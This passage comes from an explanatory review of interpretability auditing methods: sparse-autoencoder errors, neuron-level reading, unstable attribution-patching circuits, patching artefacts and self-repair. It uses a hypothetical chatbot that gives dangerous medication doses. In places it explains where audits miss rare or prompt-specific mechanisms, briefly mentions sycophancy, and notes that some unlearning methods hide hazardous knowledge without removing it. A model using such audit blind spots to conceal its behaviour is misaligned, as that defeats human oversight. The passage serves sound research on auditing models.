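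A broader test compared one feature's influence on another in the graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are useful for predicting what an intervention will do.

But these checks are coarser than the graphs. The researchers usually perturbed several features at once, tried a range of layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. This selection probably inflates the size of the reported effect, as it does when features are selected for their large effects, although the effect's direction is less likely to be due to chance.

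They also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. Over further layers, the direction of the response became gradually less accurate, and its size became very inaccurate.

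The error nodes are one reason to expect this, because they stay constant when an earlier feature changes. In the painkiller example, removing "medication doses" from the graph lowers the input to "reckless encouragement" from 10 to 6. If the unexplained 5 also depended partly on "medication doses", the input in the real model would fall further. Adding the error back makes the sums right only for the unchanged prompt, and an intervention always changes it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen scaling factors account for much of the error in the size of responses to perturbation. Larger dictionaries rebuilt the activations better, but the size of their responses was less accurate.

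### What the error contains

Researchers can't dismiss the error as random noise. Marks and colleagues badly disrupted Pythia-70M when they removed the error from the residual stream, and disrupted it less when they removed the error from the attention and MLP outputs. This may be because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed, so an error there affects all of it at once.

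Ablating only a few of the circuit's features destroyed the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, even with every error node left in place, so the error nodes could not support this task without those features. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect when the SAEs were better, which suggests that some of the error consists of features that a better dictionary would learn.

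In the 2024 study *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random points did. An SAE's error tends to lie in directions that the model uses, so the size of the error alone understates its effect on predictions.

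*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al.) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of an SAE's reconstruction error. The paper suggested that this half contains features the SAE has not learned, and that much of the rest comes from the SAE itself. Larger SAEs mostly struggled on the same passages as smaller ones, so an auditor who trains a second SAE as a check can expect it to fail in many of the same places.

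This leaves two explanations for the damage researchers see when they remove an error. The model may have lost information, or the reconstruction may have put it into a state it never normally reaches. A better dictionary could recover the missing cause in the first case, but there may be none to find in the second. Circuit tracing uses the same error nodes for both.

### Why explained variance does not protect rare features

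Developers often summarize a dictionary's quality as explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that it reconstructs. A high figure suggests that the dictionary captures common features well, but it is almost no help in judging whether the dictionary captures a rare one.

Suppose the chatbot's model has a feature for the brand that leads to dangerous doses. The feature is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens. Omitting it from the dictionary would lower the explained variance by 0.1 × 0.00001, or one millionth of the total. An explained variance of 90% would still round to 90% without it. If the features' contributions do not overlap, the unexplained 10% could contain 100,000 such features.

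Training also rewards a dictionary for reducing the average error, so it favors a common feature of modest size over a rare one that matters a great deal when it appears. Variance is a poor measure of importance, because a small component of an activation can determine the output if later layers are sensitive to it. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also learn by reconstruction, so the same caution applies to any explained-variance figure for them.

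The error on the tokens where the behaviour occurs is more informative than the average. On the misspelled malware request, the error nodes clearly showed that the explanation was incomplete. In the chatbot's case, a prompt that names the brand might also produce a large error node, and the developer would know to train a better dictionary. But the developer would need to have such a prompt already. An auditor searching for an unknown flaw usually doesn't have one and must rely on the average error.

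### Reading neurons directly

In late 2026 several researchers proposed dropping the learned dictionary, which was used because of superposition, the idea that unrelated concepts have to share neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. InceptionV1, an early image model, had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata offers the argument as a working hypothesis. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that about 90% of "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on which activations the auditor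 ignores as too weak and on what counts as one function.

Neurons are attractive for the pipeline because they leave no reconstruction error, ε. Each neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed vector to the residual stream, and these contributions sum to the MLP's output, apart from any constant term. Researchers also avoid training a second network that may work differently from the model they are studying.

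Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries over neurons. Marks and colleagues needed far fewer feature nodes than neurons to reproduce subject-verb agreement, but they warned that the comparison was unfair because the feature circuit included error nodes, and a single error node can hold much unexplained information. Ameisen and colleagues also found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on reconstruction and on automated measures of interpretability. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they built a complete circuit-tracing pipeline on neurons.

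Nobody can read every neuron, so a practical explanation keeps the strongest and drops the rest. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks. They ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, in every layer at once, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. That figure includes any errors that build up from layer to layer, but it is an average over text, so, like explained variance, it can miss errors in rare behaviour.

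The result may be less encouraging for larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. That number determines how much a person or an AI agent has to read to follow the explanation.

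Descriptions of neurons introduce their own error. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text, which is much easier to rule out than text about a similar concept. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. If an auditor replaced whole layers with descriptions, the formula for travelling errors would apply again, with rₙ standing for what the descriptions leave out.

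A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on whether researchers examine its inputs or its outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that adds the name "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John, so an auditor searching the descriptions for that name would miss it. Such neurons are easier to understand from their outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so a test that ablates one neuron at a time can easily miss a real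 contribution.

Using neurons instead of features leaves several other errors unchanged. MLP neurons do not explain why attention moves information from one token to another. Researchers still have to work out which neurons caused the output, and a neuron that stays inactive on every test prompt is as easy to miss as an inactive feature. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders also can't tell whether findings on open models hold for the leading companies' private ones, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

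In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that on safety tasks, neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text. A team that already has examples of the harm it wants to detect would therefore usually do better to train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when there are no labels, or when the team wants to know what a model has learned. Shone and Dunlap also examined models after "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how.

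## Attribution instability: circuits found in GPT-2 and Llama

Whether a pipeline starts from SAE features or plain neurons, researchers usually rely on attribution to find the ones that caused an output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated this step on the same model with slightly different prompts and settings. The resulting circuit often changed a great deal.

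The study tested GPT-2 small, Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, and the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were name completion, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model finishes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13" and should choose a number above 41.

### The causal score and its estimate

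The circuits in this study consist of edges. An edge carries one component's output to another component's input, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Each task supplies pairs of prompts: a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′ that calls for a different answer. For one pair, the causal score of edge e is

S(e) = m(x, with e carrying its value from x′) − m(x)

This is the activation-patching formula applied to a single edge, where m is again the model's preference for the right answer. The edge's overall score is the average of this value over all the pairs.

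Exact scores for GPT-2 small take about 65,000 forward passes per pair. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces them with a first-order approximation:

Ŝ(e) = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a and a′ are the edge's values on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient ∂m/∂a is computed on the clean run. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest average scores and drop any that have no path to the model's output.

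To compare two circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index:

J = number of edges in both circuits ÷ number of edges in at least one

Overlap ranges from 0, for circuits with no edge in common, to 1, for identical circuits. The researchers also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

### Why the estimate fails on a flat curve

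A gradient gives the slope of a curve at only one point. This matters for attention because the weight that an attention head puts on a token follows an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, as the token's match score changes. The curve is nearly flat where the weight is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose the painkiller chatbot has a head that puts almost all its attention on the word "maximum" in a user's question. The input to the sigmoid σ is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

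true change: σ(6) − σ(0) = 0.998 − 0.500 ≈ 0.50

gradient estimate: 6 × σ′(6) = 6 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.015

The estimate is more than 30 times too small, so an important connection would rank far down the list. The gradient at the other end gives 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which is three times too large. The same curve can therefore produce a false negative or a false positive.

Variants of EAP sample the gradient at more points. The "clean-corrupted" variant averages the gradients at the two ends, which gives 0.76 in this example. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages over several points in between, and five evenly spaced points are enough to give 0.50. One version of EAP-IG interpolates between the two prompts' inputs, and another interpolates between their internal activations.

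*AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) traces the false negatives of attribution patching in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters to two causes. The first is flat curves, especially in attention, where the gradient is too small to reflect a component's full effect. The second is cancellation, where a component's direct effect on the output can nearly offset its indirect effect through later components. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.01 instead.

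Their improved method, AtP*, has a fix for each cause. It recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, it computes the scores once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. The second fix helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

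### From noisy scores to different circuits

Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on name completion and Greater-Than. The scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. This spread comes from the model and the prompts, since exact scores involve no approximation. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, because EAP generally lowered both but lowered the mean by more.

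Averaging over prompts reduces the noise, but each edge is still either included or left out. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and the circuit has room for only one. If each edge's standard deviation is half its mean, a sample of 100 prompts will rank them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. If the standard deviation equals the mean, this rises to 36%. With 10,000 prompts, the order would almost never be wrong in either case. A circuit with many borderline edges will therefore change from sample to sample, while edges with much larger scores will stay.

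The researchers used bootstrap resampling to measure the effect on whole circuits. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the circuits. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, so the last two columns omit that task to keep the comparison fair.

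| Change to the prompts | Overlap | Circuit error | Overlap, without agreement | Circuit error, without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The averages hide large differences between models. On name completion, bootstrap overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small, 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 in the instruction-trained version. GPT-2 small had an overlap of 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, but its circuit for that task had only one edge.

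The bootstrap gave the lowest overlap, which is odd because two bootstrap samples share many prompts, so their circuits should be more alike than circuits from entirely new datasets. Méloux and colleagues attribute the result to sampling noise. But Llama-3.2-1B's name-completion circuits had an error of 0.66 in the bootstrap and only 0.15 on new datasets, so the original prompts probably differ from the new ones in other ways too. The gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is therefore not a reliable measure of sampling noise.

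Next, the researchers kept the data fixed and changed the method. They ran seven configurations on the instruction-trained Llama and compared each circuit with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. On Greater-Than, changing how they averaged the scores and what they put in place of ablated edges led to a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09. On name completion, the clean-corrupted variant's overlap was 0.07. (The choice of ablation and of corrupted prompt can also create artefacts, which the next section covers.)

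### How much a low overlap matters

For small circuits, the Jaccard index changes in large jumps. If two six-edge circuits differ in one edge, they share five of the seven edges that appear in either, so their index is 0.71. This is below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits that differ in one edge need at least nine edges each to reach 0.8, and the instruction-trained Llama's name-completion circuits had between 3 and 12. The index is also lower than the fraction of edges that two partly overlapping circuits of equal size share. At an index of 0.56, they have about 72% of their edges in common.

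Differences in circuit size lower the overlap further. The Greater-Than circuit with an overlap of 0.09 had 10 edges and the median circuit had 28, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. In the other Llama model, a circuit of 7 edges had an overlap of 0.016 with one of 448. This is the highest overlap possible for those sizes, so the larger circuit must have contained all 7 edges.

The index also gives every edge the same weight, which can hide a core of edges that recur across circuits. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once to produce 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and the most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits.

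Very different circuits can have nearly equal circuit error. The 10-edge and 28-edge Llama circuits shared only three edges but had errors of 0.20 and 0.19. In GPT-2 small, a 5-edge and a 20-edge circuit for name completion shared one edge and had errors of 0.10 and 0.11. Either circuit in a pair would do for someone who wants a small subset of the model that usually gives the same answer as the full model, but someone who wants to know where the model performs the task would get two different answers. Two circuits can also have equal errors because both are poor. The two Llama circuits for name completion with an overlap of 0.07 each had an error of 0.69, so they disagreed with the full model on most prompts.

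Steering results support this distinction between location and behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compares circuits found in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, using two different samples of prompts. The circuits' overlap was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. But the steering directions built from the circuits were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and reduced each behaviour by almost the same amount. Each direction averages over many features, so exchanging a few edges changes it little. Two samples are too few to show how often this holds.

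Claims about a circuit's location are much less consistent. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) considered a company using a circuit to meet the EU AI Act's requirement to document the general logic of a high-risk system. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small's name-completion task, all based on published practice, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how widely the computation was spread. The rule attributed about 48% of the circuits mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones. Two statements chosen at random differed 73% of the time, and standardizing the evaluation metric, the most influential setting, lowered this only to 59%.

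These figures overstate the disagreement about location, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges and the statements partly reflected their size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and looked only at which layers they pointed to, the statements contradicted each other 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The discovered circuits therefore contain some information about location. The study covers one model and one task.

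The claim that the painkiller chatbot's late layers produce the dangerous doses would be fragile if it rested on one circuit. It would be much safer to claim that subtracting a particular direction halves the number of dangerous doses on new prompts, because the developer can test that without knowing whether the circuit is the only possible one.

### Estimator noise and non-identifiability

Circuits can vary because of estimator noise or non-identifiability. More prompts or a better approximation would reduce the noise. Non-identifiability means that several circuits fit the evidence equally well and even unlimited data could not single one out. For example, if edges A and B carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, a circuit with either edge would reproduce the behaviour. A tiny difference in scores would then determine which circuit researchers report.

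Méloux and colleagues measured instability but did not establish its cause. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes clustered around several separate values. A few distinct circuits would produce this pattern, but so could a handful of borderline edges.

Later work shows that some of the instability is noise. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's value, so every sampled point counts equally. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each gradient by how much the edge's value changes at that step. For K steps with gradients gₖ and edge values aₖ, the two scores are

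EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_K₋₁) ÷ K

CEAP = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_K₋₁(a_K − a_K₋₁)

Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 5. EAP-IG weights the gradients equally and gives a score of 3.0, even though the second gradient applied to only a tenth of the change. CEAP weights each gradient by the change in its step and gives 1.4. Wu and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models, drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

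A better formula did not remove the differences between phrasings. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. The model seems to have more than one way of doing what people regard as a single task, so a circuit based on average scores depends on the mix of templates in the dataset.

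This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. But they did not paraphrase the agreement task, and they averaged scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, which can hide differences between individual prompts. A developer would be unwise to rely on the higher figure. The chatbot may use one circuit to answer "How much can I take?" and another when someone asks for a dosing table, and adding more prompts of the first kind would not reveal the second circuit.

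Some large variation in faithfulness scores is harmless. The faithfulness formula divides by the full model's effect on a prompt, so the score can be enormous when that effect is close to zero. For one agreement prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but around 80 for a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues found that such extremes mostly come from the small divisor, and that the circuit's output can still be close to the model's.

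Redundancy inside the model is another source of variation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. Redundancy does not fully explain the variation in Mahale's data, because circuits that carry out the same computation would succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits in that data did so hardly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so poor circuits may account for part of the low agreement, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size.

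Circuit discovery can give stable results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, repeated circuit discovery three times with different random seeds and data, and found overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0 among the resulting circuits. Since results differ so much between tasks and methods, researchers need to measure stability separately for each circuit they report.

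### Reporting and reducing the instability

Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing the mean overlap and the variation in circuit error from at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They also ask researchers to test other reasonable settings and to say so if a mechanism appears under only one of them. For a small circuit, reporting how often each edge appears across the resamples would help, because a single average doesn't show which edges are stable and which are borderline.

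It is also possible to build stability into the search. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run an ordinary discovery method on whatever remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. If a component appears in more than a set share τ of the runs, allowing for sampling error, they certify it as part of the circuit. If it is absent from more than that share, they certify it as outside. In all other cases they abstain and leave the component out. A certified decision will not change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

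r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59 but leaves each run with very little data. The GPT-2 experiments used 100 prompts per task, so at this setting a run keeps one prompt on average.

On three GPT-2 tasks, the certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of the EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges. On altered prompts for the hardest task, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. In an image model, circuits from 40 repetitions with different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.97. Caching the scores for each image kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

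Anani and colleagues certify that the discovery method's decision is stable, not that it is correct. If plain EAP misses an edge because of a flat curve, it will probably miss it in almost every run, and the procedure would then certify the edge as outside the circuit. The guarantee also does not cover a different discovery method, or a dataset that differs by more than r examples. Because the procedure drops unstable components, it tends to favour precision over recall. If only a few of the chatbot's prompts name the brand that leads to dangerous doses, most runs will contain none of those prompts, and the circuit will probably omit the edges that matter for that brand.

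Kramár and colleagues offer a more direct way to check for components that attribution has ranked too low. Patching every component is seldom practical, since Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a 1,024-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of the low-ranked components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that include it with that of the groups that do not. A component with a large hidden effect would create a gap between the two averages. They use a statistical test on these gaps to set an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024 candidates, at a confidence level of 90%, 99% or 99.9%.

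An auditor who found nothing could then report, for example, with 99% confidence that no unlisted component changes the measured behaviour by more than a stated amount, averaged over the chosen prompts. This limit assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up. Because it applies to an average, a component that matters for only one prompt can still be missed, and Kramár and colleagues saw a few that responded only to a particular name. The limit also covers only the components included in the search. If those are SAE features, as in OpenAI's search for the causes of misaligned answers, it doesn't cover anything the SAE's dictionary fails to capture.

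## Patching artefacts: effects created by the intervention itself

Attribution methods approximate the scores that exact patching would give. But exact patching measures how a model behaves after researchers have altered it, and the alteration can create an effect that is absent from ordinary runs or hide one that occurs in them. Using more prompts or a better approximation won't correct these artefacts.

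### How a patch can create an effect

A component such as an MLP usually carries many features, so researchers often patch along a single direction in its activations and leave the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such patching can make a component look important when it plays no part in the behaviour.

Suppose one component of the painkiller chatbot produces an activation of only two numbers. The first is 1 if the user names a certain brand and −1 if not, but it does not affect the rest of the model. Increasing the second would raise the recommended dose, but it is 0 on every prompt. The component therefore does not affect how the chatbot responds to the brand.

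The developer takes a prompt without the brand, with activation b = (−1, 0), and a prompt with the brand, with activation s = (1, 0). The developer then patches from s into b along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, using the formula

patched activation = b + (s·v − b·v)v

Here s·v is how far s extends in the direction v. It equals 1/√2, and b·v equals −1/√2, so the difference is √2 and

patched activation = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

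The second number has gone from 0 to 1, and the chatbot recommends a higher dose, but no prompt ever produces the activation (0, 1). Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant. The diagonal tracks the brand only because of the disconnected coordinate and changes the dose only because of the dormant one, though to the developer it seems to be the direction that carries information about the brand to the dose.

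The developer can expose the artefact by replacing the whole activation. This gives (1, 0), and the dose stays the same because the second number is still 0. The developer can also remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along what is left, (0, 1). The activations for both prompts have 0 as their second number, so this patch changes nothing.

### The artefact in GPT-2

Real models have many disconnected directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 neuron activations and compresses them into 768 numbers for the residual stream. At least 2,304 independent directions in the activation space therefore have no effect on the MLP's output.

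Makelov and colleagues tested the name-completion task, in which the model must track whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They ran the search in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and again in the residual stream just after that layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a larger reduction makes the wrong name more likely.

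| What the researchers patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so they removed the part that could not affect the attention of the three heads that copy the right name.)

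The MLP direction lost most of its effect in both checks, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting does not explain the MLP result. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Finding a direction that has an effect is therefore weak evidence about what that MLP has learned.

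The same pattern appeared with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching from "The Colosseum is in" along one MLP direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

This may explain other researchers' finding that ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights, also works in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits by intervening on single directions, and scored each intervention by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, with 1 as the maximum. Without the disconnected part, every score was below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success is not evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

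The researchers expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Such an MLP receives the communicated information as input, so its activations tend to track that information even if its output does not. Another direction in the MLP can usually add to the part of the residual stream that carries the information. DAS can produce such a direction simply by combining these two.

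### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The group, which includes developers of DAS, regards these directions as real discoveries about how networks represent information.

Part of their case is that a network can have several correct descriptions. If the two numbers in the chatbot's activation are a and b, the dose depends only on b, but b can also be written as

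b = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2

On this description, the component carries two signals about the brand, which cancel because one is subtracted from the other. Both are 0.5 with the brand and −0.5 without it. Patching along the diagonal changes only the first signal, so the result is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. The patch has then separated two existing pathways rather than created a new one. Wu and colleagues make this argument with a slightly larger network, and point out that linear algebra gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another.

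Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a direction that both sides agree carries the signal. In their network, the activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The agreed direction is the third number. But this direction also has a disconnected part, since raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and patched from x = 5 into x = 1, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full change. They expect the same in real models, because activations can also vary in directions that later layers don't use.

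The 20% figure holds only if the remaining part of the direction is left at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula assumes, patching gives the full output of 5. But the illusory direction in the same network then also gives 5, so the objection to the test still holds, now because the test cannot tell the two directions apart.

Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they regard the lower figure as a null result. A 50% fall in preference can be trivial, such as a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so a few effects of this size could together change the answer.

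The criticism of the factual patches is stronger, because the search fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The search could have found a direction that just makes the model give the other prompt's answer. This objection does not apply to the name-completion task, where the test sentences were new.

The main disagreement is over whether a model's built-in parts, such as MLPs and attention heads, have a special role in explaining it. Makelov and colleagues think these parts do, because heads and MLPs tend to have different functions. They also find it implausible that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in so many MLPs. Wu and colleagues accept that several descriptions can be correct if each predicts the effects of interventions.

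The experiment with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues on claims about location. If DAS can find a direction in an MLP that has learned nothing, finding one in a trained MLP is poor evidence that the model uses it. The dispute matters less for steering, because the developer could use the diagonal to change the chatbot's doses if it worked reliably on new prompts. The developer still could not conclude that the component causes the dangerous doses in ordinary use.

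### Self-repair

The hydra effect, or self-repair, causes the opposite error by making a component look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They compared two measures of an attention layer's importance. The layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the layer and let the change affect later layers.

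For most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it. When a layer in the middle of the model was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than before. In other cases, late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less.

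Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and the model sometimes did better without the head, so researchers can't correct an ablation score by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

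Some of this repair happens without any change in other components' outputs. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

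A small ablation score can be correct. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3, which is the head's net contribution in an ordinary run. The score is misleading only if the researcher treats it as a measure of everything the head does, or if a backup component that was inactive before the ablation compensates for the loss.

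In newer models, a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream, even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of adjacent layers over about 100,000 tokens. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2 in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. When the researchers changed the size of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Much patching research uses GPT-2, so its results may be a poor guide to how newer models respond to an intervention.

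Self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than you would expect from these figures. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they stay at the top of the ranking even after losing a large fraction of their scores. Components closer to the cutoff are more likely to be missed. If the chatbot's developer keeps only components with an effect of at least 0.5, one with a direct effect of 1.0 would score only 0.3 after 70% repair, and the developer would discard it. Ablating it together with its likely backups could reveal the effect, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

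### How the choice of ablation changes the score

An ablation score depends on what researchers put in place of the original activation. Replacing it with zero removes everything the component contributes. Replacing it with the average over similar prompts removes only what differs between them. Using an activation from another prompt also keeps what the prompts have in common, but adds details specific to that prompt.

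The paper that first described GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) scored the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Replacing ablated activations with activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

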